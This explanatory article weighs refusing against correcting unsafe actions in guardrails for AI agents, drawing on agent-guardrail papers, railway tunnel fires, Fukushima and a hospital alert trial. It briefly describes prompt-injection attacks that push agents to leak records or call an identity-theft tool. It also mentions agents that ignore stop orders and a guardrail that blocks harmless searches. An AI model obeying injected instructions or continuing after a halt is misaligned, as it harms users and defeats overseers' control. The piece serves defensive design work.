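# When automated guardrails should correct an unsafe action instead of refusing it

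## What a guardrail can do when it detects danger

A guardrail is a mechanism outside an automated system that checks the system's actions while it runs and can intervene when one looks dangerous. Aircraft and trains have had guardrails for decades, and developers now put them around AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to do things like run code, change records, send messages and make payments. When a guardrail detects danger, it can stop the action and leave the rest to a person, or it can act to make the situation safe, as a car does when it brakes because the driver hasn't. Most guardrails for AI agents only stop the action and leave the rest to a person.

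*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a user who asks an AI agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, who receives money regularly, but a friend or a new employee could share his name. Suppose the agent has prepared a transfer to the employee. AgentSpec is a small programming language for rules that catch such cases. A rule has a trigger (a transfer is about to run), a check (the recipient is not a verified family member) and an enforcement (pause, and ask the user to confirm). The user here is the *operator*, the person responsible for the system who can watch it, take over from it or override the guardrail.

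Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use terms from control engineering to divide a guardrail into parts. The *monitor* scores whether a proposed action is safe. The *fallback policy* is the rule or model that chooses a replacement action. An intervention scheme lets the agent's own action through when the monitor's score is above zero and otherwise switches to the fallback policy's action. In the rule about Bob, the monitor is the family-member check, and there is no fallback policy because the rule hands the problem to the user. Pandya and colleagues point to the same gap in existing guardrails for language models, which typically detect an unsafe action but prescribe no remedy.

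### From warning to repair

The possible responses run from those in which the guardrail does very little by itself to those in which it does nearly everything.

1. It can warn. The transfer goes ahead, and the user gets a message that this Bob is not a relative. The buzzer that sounds when a car drifts out of its lane works this way: the driver still does the steering.
2. It can return feedback and let the agent try again. The agent learns that the recipient failed the check and goes back to the contact list. Anyone who has had an online form come back with the postcode marked in red has met this response.
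3. It can ask a person. This is *deferral*: the guardrail leaves the decision to someone else and waits for the answer, as a bank does when it texts a cardholder about an odd purchase and holds the payment until the reply.
4. It can block. In a *refusal* the guardrail stops an action or halts the system and changes nothing else. A microwave oven will not start with its door open.
5. It can substitute another action, for instance a transfer to the son's account. This is a *correction*, in which the guardrail takes or substitutes an action of its own to keep or restore safety. Automatic emergency braking in a car is the familiar case.
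6. It can *repair*, which is a correction made after the action has run, to undo or contain its effects. The guardrail recalls the $100 from the employee's bank. A sprinkler does the same sort of work on a fire that has already started.

The responses are ordered by how much the guardrail does, not by how much trouble it causes. Blocking a payment on the day the rent is due may do more harm than making a well-chosen substitution. Real systems also mix responses according to the stakes. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes four tiers of enforcement, including one that allows known safe data flows without asking the user and another that requires the user to confirm anything ambiguous or high-stakes, such as putting private information in an email.

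### Four verdicts in a current system

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, Oracle AI, October 2026) describes a guardrail for applications that use one or more AI agents. In its running example, one agent queries a company database for department statistics and another emails a summary. A malicious instruction hidden in a database result could cause the agents to disclose private records or email an outsider.

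MAS-Guard runs separate checks on each event, such as a user's message, a tool call or a message between agents. Each check returns only whether it found a violation, and why. The application's owner configures a policy that maps each violation to an intervention, so every event ends with one of four verdicts. *Allow* lets the event through. *Reflection* also lets it through, but sends the agent feedback so it can change course. *Confirmation* pauses the event until the user approves it. *Block* prevents the event from running or reaching its recipient.

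When several checks on the same event disagree, MAS-Guard applies the most restrictive verdict, in the order block, confirmation, reflection, allow. If one check on an outgoing email calls for confirmation and another for a block, MAS-Guard blocks the email without asking the user. This rule makes the outcome predictable and needs no other AI model to settle disagreements. Across six benchmarks and three agent models, the full system cut the share of successful attacks from 27–31% to 4–9%, while success on ordinary tasks fell by at most 1.6 percentage points.

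The guardrail takes no action of its own under any of the four verdicts. Reflection leaves the correction to the agent, confirmation leaves the decision to the user, and a block stops the action without replacing it. Separate optional rules in the configuration can isolate or redirect an agent after enough violations within a set window. The checks also cannot undo side effects that have already occurred inside an agent whose workings they cannot observe, as Kachuee and colleagues note.

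Blocking an attack can also stop the user's legitimate task. In one of Kachuee and colleagues' test cases, a user asks an agent to research recent advances in quantum computing and summarise them, but an attacker has appended a demand to call an identity-theft tool. MAS-Guard blocked the message before the agent had planned anything, which prevented the theft but left the user without a summary. ToolSafe, a rival guardrail, let the message in and later blocked the call to the theft tool, but the agent did not return to the research. Both outcomes count as successful defences in the attack statistics. The researchers conclude from this case that recovery after an intervention matters as much as the decision to intervene.

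Adding corrections to such a system would take more than a fifth verdict. "Most restrictive wins" works because the four verdicts can be ranked by strictness, but it can't choose between corrections, which have no such ranking. If one check proposes paying the son instead and another proposes moving the money into savings, neither correction is stricter, so the guardrail needs another way to choose.

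AgentSpec allows corrections. Its rules can stop the agent, ask the user to inspect the action, or have an AI model re-examine the situation, much as in MAS-Guard. They can also invoke the guardrail's own action, which someone must have written into the rule beforehand.

### The second judgment

A refusal depends mainly on correctly judging that something is wrong, while a correction also depends on correctly judging that a particular action will fix the problem.

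The guardrail can hold the $100 based only on the fact that the recipient is not family. To pay the son instead, it must also correctly infer that the user meant him. If the user actually meant to pay the employee back for lunch, refusing the payment would be unnecessary and would cause a delay and a second request. Changing the recipient to the son would send $100 to the wrong person without paying the employee back.

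Correction can fail because the alarm is false or because the substitute action is wrong, and these errors compound. If, hypothetically, 90 of every 100 alarms are genuine and the substitute action works in 80% of the genuine cases, correction succeeds 72 times. Of the other 28 alarms, 10 are false and 18 are genuine but lead to wrong substitute actions, which a better monitor would not prevent.

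The second judgment can come from a person who writes the remedy in advance, as in AgentSpec, or from training. Pandya and colleagues train a monitor and a fallback policy together on the consequences of actions, such as collisions or an empty bank account. This applies to AI agents what control engineers call a safety filter. Writing good rules in advance appears hard to automate, though the evidence comes from an older model, OpenAI's o1. AgentSpec kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario tested with the rules Wang and colleagues used, but in five out of eight scenarios when o1 generated the rules.

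Refusing an action is less demanding than correcting it, but it can stop legitimate tasks. Kachuee and colleagues report that a guardrail called AgentDoG blocked a harmless web search for the name of the Zodiac killer, leaving the user without an answer. Across all their ordinary tasks, the agent model GPT-5.6-Terra scored 50.0% without a guardrail and 25.5% with AgentDoG.

Refusing to act can also cause harm. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that causes an accident by refusing to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed. Refusal protects people only if it leaves the system in a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without harm until help arrives. A bank transfer can usually be held safely in this way.

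### An older scale for the same choice

Engineers faced this choice long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and their work gave the field a scale of ten *levels of automation*, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

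Most of the responses above fit on this scale. A warning with advice is at level 4, deferral at about level 5, and a correction that the guardrail reports afterwards at level 7. At level 6, which MAS-Guard's verdicts don't include, the guardrail announces what it will do in thirty seconds unless the operator objects. Refusal fits the scale badly because a guardrail that blocks a payment decides alone, as at level 7, but does nothing in the payment's place.

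*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates four stages, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This suits guardrails because the monitor belongs to the analysis stage and the fallback policy to the choice of action, so a designer can automate one fully and the other hardly at all.

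A ground proximity warning system automatically detects that an aircraft is about to hit terrain and plays the words "pull up!" to the pilots. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) rates this system at level 4 for the choice of action. It rates automatic ground collision avoidance, which watches for the same danger but takes control if the pilot does not respond, at level 7. The argument for taking control is that pilots often perform worse after the alarm sounds, when a mistake can cause a crash.

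*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* objects to the ten levels because they put automation and human control on a single scale, where more of one means less of the other. It argues that designers should aim for both high automation and high human control. In principle, a corrective guardrail can provide both by acting within a fraction of a second and still giving the operator an easy way to cancel.

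More recent scales rate an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as the agent's ability to operate independent of human intervention or guidance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts for rating risk. At the first level the user is an "operator", meaning here someone who directs everything the agent does, and at the last the user is an observer who can only monitor. How much the guardrail does alone is set separately, so an agent that works for hours without help can have a guardrail that only warns, or one that corrects.

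### Correcting a person and correcting a machine

Automatic ground collision avoidance corrects a human pilot, who still has a hand on the stick when the guardrail takes over. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* describes the flight tests. The test team at first let pilots override the system at any time, since pilots insist on final authority over their aircraft. The team then found that overriding it in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude. It therefore restricted what the pilot could do with the stick during a recovery, but kept a switch that turns the system off. Choosing between hard and soft protection means deciding how far such a correction should yield to the person at the controls.

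When a guardrail corrects an AI agent, it corrects a machine, and the human operator is less directly involved. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the equivalent in robotics: a separate safety layer checks each action that the robot's main controller proposes, and modifies it or hands control to a simpler backup controller before anything unsafe runs. The main controller cannot override the correction. Similarly, if the guardrail sits between the agent and its tools, the agent's original action never runs, although the agent may propose it again on the next step. The operator may be doing other work at the time and may learn of the correction only later, if at all. To understand what happened, the operator has to work out what both the agent and the guardrail did.

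Human factors research covers both arrangements, but not all of its findings apply to AI agents. The altitude that pilots lost by pulling against the system depends on the human arm and how people react to a sudden manoeuvre, so it predicts little about an AI agent. A study of how quickly a supervisor notices that an automatic system has changed its behaviour is more relevant, because an AI agent's operator has the same job.

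Some systems combine the two. Pandya and colleagues tested their guardrail in three settings, including one where an AI assistant advises a human driver. In that setting, the guardrail corrects the assistant's advice before it reaches the driver, who is free to ignore it.

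## Checking whether stopping is safe

Refusing an action is simpler than correcting it, so a designer should first check whether refusing would be enough. That depends on what keeps happening after the system stops. An oven that shuts off when it detects a fault only delays dinner, but a freezer that does the same ruins the food, because the kitchen keeps warming it.

A safe state has to last until help arrives, so the same condition can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. A freezer without power is in a safe state if the repairer comes within two hours, and isn't if the owner is away for a week. Four questions test whether a halt would leave a system in a safe state:

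1. Which processes continue? Halting a machine does not halt the fire, the illness, the deadline or the other machines around it.
2. How long will it be until one of them does harm?
3. Who will take over, and when? The time to count runs until that person has noticed the halt, understood it and done something useful, which can be long after the alarm sounds.
4. What does the halt leave half finished?

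Stopping is safe if help will arrive before the harm does and the unfinished work causes no damage in the meantime. Designers have to determine whether both conditions hold when they build the guardrail, since there may be only seconds to act once it detects danger.

### Two fires in one tunnel

Trains caught fire in Japan's 13.87-kilometre Hokuriku railway tunnel in 1969 and again in 1972. *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire* (Hisamune and Nakayama, 2015) reconstructed what each crew did, largely from newspaper reports of the time.

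At 6:18 a.m. on 6 December 1969, a conductor on the sleeper express *Nihonkai* found a fire in the generator car, just behind the locomotive. About 500 people were on board. Japanese National Railways' manual required the crew to stop on the spot. The train was in a tunnel, and the driver judged that stopping there would hinder evacuation and firefighting, so he kept going. The rest of the crew used extinguishers to keep the fire from spreading and moved passengers out of the two nearest coaches. At about 6:25 the train stopped in the open, 300 metres past the tunnel exit. The crew uncoupled the generator car, and firefighters put the fire out by about seven. Nobody was hurt, but the railway disciplined the driver for breaking the rule.

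Just after one in the morning on 6 November 1972, a passenger on the express *Kitaguni*, which was carrying 761 people, reported a fire in the dining car. This driver followed the manual and stopped at 1:13, 5.3 kilometres into the tunnel. The crew's extinguishers failed to put out the fire, so they began to separate the burning car from the rest of the train. By 1:34 they had freed the coaches behind it, but smoke and flames kept them from freeing those in front. They then decided to drive the front part of the train out of the tunnel, but the electricity failed at 1:52, before they could do so. The driver telephoned to ask for power, and the controllers refused because they feared electrocutions and a fiercer fire.

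The order to leave the train came nearly an hour after the fire broke out, and it never reached everyone in the front coaches, where the deaths occurred. Some passengers there set off on foot without instructions, and a train on the other track picked up about 250 people. Thirty people died of carbon monoxide poisoning and 714 were injured.

The halt failed on the first three questions. Smoke kept filling the tunnel and could kill within minutes, and nobody could get 761 people out in that time. A train normally crossed the tunnel in about ten minutes, so Hisamune and Nakayama estimate that the *Kitaguni* could have been outside in five to ten. Stopping also removed the option of driving out, because the train could still move under its own power at 1:13 but not at 1:52.

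The two fires differed in more than the driver's decision. The 1969 fire on the *Nihonkai* was in a generator car at the head of the train, while the 1972 fire on the *Kitaguni* was in a dining car with passenger coaches on both sides, so people might have died in 1972 even if the driver had kept going. The railway nevertheless accepted the 1969 driver's reasoning. It replaced the rule to always stop on the spot with one to leave the tunnel first if the train can still run, and it withdrew the driver's punishment. Hisamune and Nakayama count that punishment among the reasons the 1972 crew followed the manual.

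Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* points out that the old rule applied regardless of the tunnel's length. Stopping a burning train at once makes sense on open track, where passengers can climb down into fresh air. The new rule isn't right everywhere either, because moving to a better place can itself cause harm, as it did in 2023 when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

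### A fail-safe that cut off the cooling

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of the three reactors then running at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The shutdown worked as designed and stopped the chain reaction. Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after that, however, and something has to carry the heat away. In Unit 1, the oldest reactor, this was the job of two *isolation condensers*. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) and the Japanese investigations describe how a safety feature came to shut them off:

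1. Steam from the reactor flows through a pipe into tubes in a tank of cool water, condenses, and returns to the reactor as water. This needs no pump, and the condensers could run for about eight hours without mains or generator power.
2. Each condenser has four valves on its pipes. Two sit inside the reactor's containment and have motors that run on alternating current (AC). The other two sit outside, with motors that run on direct current (DC).
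3. A broken pipe would let radioactive steam escape. Sensors therefore compare the pressure on the two sides of a bend in the pipe, and a large difference, which indicates that steam is rushing out through a break, makes a control circuit close all four valves.
4. The detection circuit itself needs DC power. If that power fails, the circuit produces the same signal as it would for a broken pipe, so a dead detector leaves the pipe sealed.
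5. The tsunami flooded the plant's electrical rooms. The detection circuit lost power and the valves received the command to close, although no pipe had broken.
6. A motor-driven valve moves only while its motor has power. How far each valve closed therefore depended on which supply failed first. Nobody could reach the inner valves by hand, and without AC power nobody could reopen them.

The operators were supposed to take over, but the control room had also lost its lights and instruments, so they couldn't see what state the plant was in. They at first assumed that the condenser was working, and took about three hours to realise that it wasn't. Staff at the site's emergency centre realised this only at about 23:50, some eight hours after the tsunami, when radiation readings already pointed to damaged fuel. *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017), by a working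 group of the Science Council of Japan, reports that the plant's owner, TEPCO, told the group it had no manual and no training for the loss of all power.

Investigators still disagree about how far the valves closed. A government committee concluded that the inner valves of the condenser then in use were open only slightly, too little to cool the reactor properly. A commission of the Diet, Japan's parliament, said instead that hydrogen from the damaged core had clogged the tubes, which was why the condenser did not respond when operators reopened its outer valves at 18:18. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reviewed both accounts in *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014). It found that the loss of control power had closed an outer valve on each condenser and that the second condenser's inner valves had probably stayed open. It could not determine the position of the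 first condenser's inner valves. The National Research Council thinks these closed most of the way, but no one can be certain until they can be inspected.

Unit 2 had a different cooling system, whose valves stay where they are when the power fails, a design engineers call "fail-as-is". The system ran for almost three days with nobody able to control it. The Science Council's working group argues that the same design in Unit 1 would have kept the condenser going for about eight hours and delayed the meltdown. But the outcome would also have depended on where the valves happened to be when the power failed. Unit 2's operators had restarted their system at 15:39, two minutes before they lost power. Unit 1's operators had been opening and closing one valve to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and had last closed it at 15:34, about three minutes before the power failed. With a fail-as-is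 design, that valve would have stayed shut until someone reopened it.

Calling a design "fail-safe" is incomplete without naming the hazard it protects against. Closing the valves was a safeguard against leaks, but it also cut off the reactor's only working means of cooling. Developers of guardrails for AI agents also choose which hazard to protect against when they decide what happens if the monitor crashes. Blocking every action until the monitor recovers prevents unchecked actions, but it leaves the agent's current task unfinished.

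### What a blocked prescription costs

Disasters show that a stop can kill, but a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals is a better guide to the harm ordinary blocking can do. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested a computer alert for the combination of warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect enough to cause bleeding. The alert was a "nearly hard stop", which a clinician could not simply click past. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either this alert or the usual practice.

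With the block, clinicians responded to 57.2% of alerts as the researchers wanted, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group, Penn Medicine reported. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the block had received a necessary drug too late. The delays lasted up to three days, according to the International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people".

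The alert fired 194 times in the group with the block, and clinicians gave the desired response 111 times. At the control group's rate, they would have done so about 26 times anyway, so the block changed roughly 85 orders. It also delayed four necessary treatments, about one for every 21 orders changed. The trial mainly measured whether clinicians reordered the drug, so we can't tell from it how many bleeds the block prevented. We would need that number to compare expected losses.

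The four patients' illnesses continued after the halt. The alert could detect a dangerous combination of drugs but could not supply a substitute, so the clinician had to find another way to treat the patient.

### Halting an AI agent halfway

Suppose an AI agent is moving 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, and a guardrail halts it after 25,000. If the company's website already reads from the new database, 15,000 customers can't log in. If customers can still change their details in both, the two copies differ more every hour. A payroll run that stops after 120 of 200 payments leaves 80 people unpaid, and an operator who restarts it from the beginning will pay the other 120 twice. If an agent replacing a leaked password halts after creating the new one but before cancelling the old one, anyone who has the old one can still get in.

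Software engineers can partly solve this problem with a *transaction*, a group of database changes where either all take effect or none do, so stopping partway through leaves the database as it was before. Transactions usually don't cover emails the agent has sent or payments that have reached another bank.

Recent guidance on AI agents treats a safe halt as a procedure with several steps. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates test scenarios for agents, includes scenarios in which a person interrupts a running task. To pass, the agent must make no further changes, hold or cancel its queued operations, keep a checkpoint of its progress, report that it has paused and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the interruption but carries on fails. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) says that overseers also need to track any work the agent has handed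 to other agents, since halting the first agent does not halt the others. It also calls for a safe way to resume if the interruption was a mistake.

The test in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* doesn't let an agent clean up after someone interrupts it. If the agent has decrypted a file of customer data, it can't delete the file, because deletion is a further change and isn't on the list of permitted actions. This resembles the old railway rule, but there is a better reason for it. An operator needs a stop order to work every time, and an agent that may keep working whenever it judges the work necessary for safety has an excuse to ignore any stop order. Someone else could do the cleanup instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the environment the agent runs in responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.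 The guardrail could then stop the agent completely and delete the file itself, which would be a correction.

### Duties left undone

To do that, a guardrail has to know what the agent has left undone. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) tests how well AI models can tell. An *unfulfilled obligation*, as the paper defines it, is a safety-critical action that an agent should have taken but didn't. For example, an agent may be allowed to use a secret key for its task but fail to remove it afterwards.

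They first measured how common such omissions are. They ran two AI models as coding agents on real software tasks with separate tests for function and security, and looked only at runs whose code worked. Another AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then labelled what had gone wrong in the insecure ones. With GLM-5.3 as the agent, 56.92% of the runs contained an unfulfilled obligation and 30.00% a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. In one run, the agent added a "remember me" feature to a login page but no check to reject expired sessions, so an old login still worked after it should have expired. A guardrail that checks only for forbidden actions would not have caught this.

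Feng and colleagues then built a test from real agent runs. Two experienced software engineers checked the labels, which left 120 runs with at least one unfulfilled obligation and 120 with none. Of the 14 existing models tested, the best found 48.97% of the obligations, and none produced a complete and correct list for more than 10.00% of the runs that had any. The three models built specifically as guards found at most 5.60%. Five of the stronger models found an average of 42.82% when the earliest obligation arose at most four steps before the end of the run, but only 25.48% when it arose more than sixteen steps before the end.

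Training helped. A small model trained on 40,000 synthetic examples found 57.52% of the obligations and gave a complete and correct list 21.67% of the time. It reported an obligation in 13 of the 120 runs that had none. When a coding agent received this model's list just before finishing, the share of tasks it completed both correctly and securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. Only asking the agent to recheck its work raised that share to 8.1%.

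These results are only indirect evidence about halts by a guardrail, because the agents in the study stopped on their own when they judged the task finished. Many of the omissions were also features missing from the code, such as the session check, and a halt would not have caused those. It still seems likely that an agent stopped at an arbitrary moment leaves at least as much undone as one that chooses when to stop. The low scores suggest that a guardrail can't yet rely on a model to identify unfinished work afterwards. Recording each unfinished item as it arises is more dependable, for instance by logging a decrypted file as soon as the agent creates it.

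### The wording of EU law

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring that high-risk AI systems have a safe state. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A button that only cuts the power would not satisfy this wording if cutting the power is dangerous.

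The requirement covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, and many AI agents fall outside that class. It applies "as appropriate and proportionate". It concerns a person stopping the system, so it does not directly address guardrails that halt a system automatically. The article also does not define a safe state.

It also does not apply yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendments that postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of the technical standards that could specify what a safe halt involves are still being developed.

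### When stopping is the right default

Stopping is safe for most of what an AI agent does. Blocking a digital action before it runs usually changes nothing and causes a short delay. If a guardrail blocks a command to delete a folder, the folder is still there. If it blocks an email, the user can read the draft and send it a minute later. Blocking is also easy to understand. An operator who knows that a blocked action changed nothing does not have to work out what the guardrail did, as they might after a correction.

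The accidents are also a biased sample, because investigators study the stops that went wrong and nobody reports on trains that halted for a fault and left ten minutes later. Hisamune and Nakayama make a similar complaint about their own field, where researchers examine fatal fires and neglect those the crew handled well.

One argument for having agents stop more often than they do comes from *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which reports that agents are safer when they can quit a task selectively. Its more detailed instructions tell an agent to quit if it can't rule out bad consequences for any available action, but not while some other action is definitely safe or it can safely gather more information. The 1969 driver reasoned in much the same way, but no option on a burning train was definitely safe, so the driver had to choose between worse and better ones.

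Whether stopping is safe also depends on how much the guardrail stops. Blocking a single action leaves the agent running, so it can still delete its temporary files or finish the payroll. If the guardrail halts the agent altogether, the agent can do neither. For a web search, a draft or a single unsent message, the four questions are quick to answer, and the guardrail should block the action. They need more careful thought when a task changes records in several steps, opens something that someone must later close, or has a deadline that will pass while the system waits.

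## Weighing correction against refusal

Correcting an unsafe action can do more harm than stopping it, even when stopping it would leave the system in danger. A designer can compare the two by estimating how much harm each would cause over many alarms.

### A rule for choosing

The comparison uses these quantities:

- T is the number of true alarms, in which the action really was dangerous, and F is the number of false alarms.
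- H is the harm a dangerous action does if nothing prevents it.
- s is the chance that stopping prevents the harm, and r is the chance that correcting prevents it.
- c is the cost of a needless stop, and d is the cost of a needless correction.

For the $100 transfer to the wrong Bob, H is the lost money, c is a short delay and a second request, and d is the trouble of paying the son when the user meant the employee.

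If the guardrail refuses, each true alarm still ends in harm with probability 1 − s, and each false alarm costs c. The same reasoning applies to correcting, with r and d:

Loss from refusing = T × H × (1 − s) + F × c

Loss from correcting = T × H × (1 − r) + F × d

Correcting is better when its loss is smaller, which simplifies to:

**Correct when T × H × (r − s) > F × (d − c)**

The left side is how much more harm correcting prevents than refusing, and the right side is how much more loss correcting causes than refusing when nothing was wrong. Dangers that the monitor misses appear on neither side because neither response affects them.

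A needless correction is usually worse than a needless stop, so correcting can be the better choice only if it is more likely than stopping to prevent the harm (r > s). Holding the transfer to Bob prevents the loss almost every time, so s is close to 1 and even an excellent fallback policy would not do meaningfully better. In the Hokuriku tunnel, s was low because the fire kept burning after the train stopped.

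Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are dangerous. The monitor detects 95% of the dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 2% of the safe ones, so T = 95 and F = 198. Let H = 100, s = 0.7, r = 0.9, c = 1 and d = 5. Refusing then loses 2,850 in harm and 198 in needless stops, for a total of 3,048. Correcting loses 950 in harm and 990 in needless corrections, for a total of 1,940. Letting all the flagged actions run would lose 9,500.

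Changing one number at a time shows how easily the answer flips:

| Change to the example | Loss from refusing | Loss from correcting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,048 | 1,940 | Correct |
| A needless correction costs 12 instead of 5 | 3,048 | 3,326 | Refuse |
| Stopping prevents 95% of the harm instead of 70% | 673 | 1,940 | Refuse |
| 0.1% of actions are dangerous instead of 1% | 485 | 1,094 | Refuse |

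Correction is no longer better than refusal once d exceeds about 10.6. It is easy to underestimate d because it includes the time people spend working out what the guardrail did and reversing it.

The rule treats all alarms alike, so a designer should apply it separately to each kind of alarm. A guardrail might correct a leaked password and refuse a suspicious payment. The rule also needs estimates of s and r, which can't be obtained by measuring the monitor alone. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a method for learning rules that decide when to interrupt an AI agent, with statistical guarantees about detection and false interventions. The guarantees don't cover whether the intervention helps, which depends on the application. For an agent that is wasting resources, the paper suggests either ending the run and returning the best result so far or handing the remaining work to a cheaper model.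 The same alarm could trigger either intervention, and their results would be very different.

### False alarms when danger is rare

In the original example, 95 of the 293 alarms are genuine, about a third, even though the monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags only 2% of safe ones. Safe actions are so much more common that the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the dangerous actions caught. If only 0.1% of actions were dangerous, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be genuine.

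With the costs in the example, correction is the better choice as long as at least one alarm in six is genuine. This monitor reaches that level when about 42 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. If dangerous actions are rarer than that, the guardrail should refuse, even if the monitor and the remedy work as well as before. A benchmark can hide this problem. If half the actions in a test set are attacks, 98% of the same monitor's alarms will be genuine, but that percentage could be much lower for an agent that mostly updates spreadsheets and rarely attempts anything dangerous.

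Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured the effect with simulated robots controlled by AI models. They saved the state of the simulation at many points in each run, then replayed it from each point with different responses to compare the outcomes when the robot carried on and when something intervened. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset, in which the robot abandons the attempt and starts again, and 0.1 to the time taken by a typical successful run.

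One monitor raised an alarm when a robot's arm had stopped making progress. On one of the two main tests it caught 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping there saved the remaining steps, equivalent to about 0.09 of a reset on the researchers' figures, while a false alarm lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. It therefore took about 14 caught failures to offset one false alarm, and only 14% of runs failed. The monitor's savings could offset false alarms on 1.0% of successful runs, but it raised them on 7.25%. Even a detector that spotted every failure at the first step would have saved only enough to offset a false-alarm rate of 2.0–3.3% across the main tests.

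Correcting the robot worked better than stopping it. The researchers kept the same alarms but replaced the reset with a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released any object it was holding, drew back and resumed the task. This cut the monitors' excess cost over never intervening by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Even so, the researchers couldn't show that any monitor did better than leaving the robot alone on the main tests. With a deliberately weakened robot that failed more often, one monitor's resets did better than not intervening in three of six evaluations.

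Leaving the robot alone was hard to improve on because H was small. Every failed run ran out of time without breaking anything. H is much larger for an AI agent that can delete a company's records, which justifies accepting many more false alarms. Even so, the finding that a good detector can make a system worse carries over to AI agents. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite a study by Vasudev and colleagues of agents built on language models, in which interventions rescued some failing runs but disrupted others that would have succeeded.

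### Warning a driver or acting for one

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability to compare warning a driver with acting in the driver's place. They considered drivers who fail to do something necessary and drivers who are about to do something dangerous.

In the first case the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. The computer has to judge correctly that the traffic is unsafe (U) and that the driver is taking no action (NA). Quotation marks show the computer's judgment, so P("U"|U) is the chance that it judges the traffic unsafe when the traffic really is unsafe. A warning also needs the driver to initiate an action (IA) in response:

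P(warning prevents the accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

P(automatic braking prevents the accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The formulas differ only in the last factor, which can't exceed 1, so braking always prevents at least as many accidents as warning. Suppose the computer recognises danger 95% of the time and an inactive driver 99% of the time, and the driver responds properly to 70% of warnings. Warnings would then prevent about 66% of these accidents and automatic braking about 94%.

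When the traffic is safe (S) and the driver is rightly doing nothing, a needless warning and needless braking are equally likely, each with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). A needless warning irritates the driver and erodes trust, but needless braking can get the car hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan don't quantify this difference, but the decision rule does if s is the chance that a warning works and c is the harm done by a needless one.

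In the second case the driver is about to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. The computer must recognise the driver's action (A) and the danger. A warning works only if the driver then breaks off (BO) the manoeuvre:

P(warning prevents the accident) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

P(hard protection prevents the accident) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Hard protection means that the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, so it is closer to a refusal than to a correction. Soft protection stiffens the wheel but lets a determined driver push through, so its formula ends with the probability that the driver gives way, P(BO|soft protection). Warnings, soft protection and hard protection are equally likely to go off during a safe lane change. A warning is then pointless, soft protection makes the driver push harder on the wheel, and hard protection prevents the lane change.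 Deciding who has the final say depends partly on whether people will accept being prevented from changing lanes when it is safe.

#### Two assumptions behind the equations

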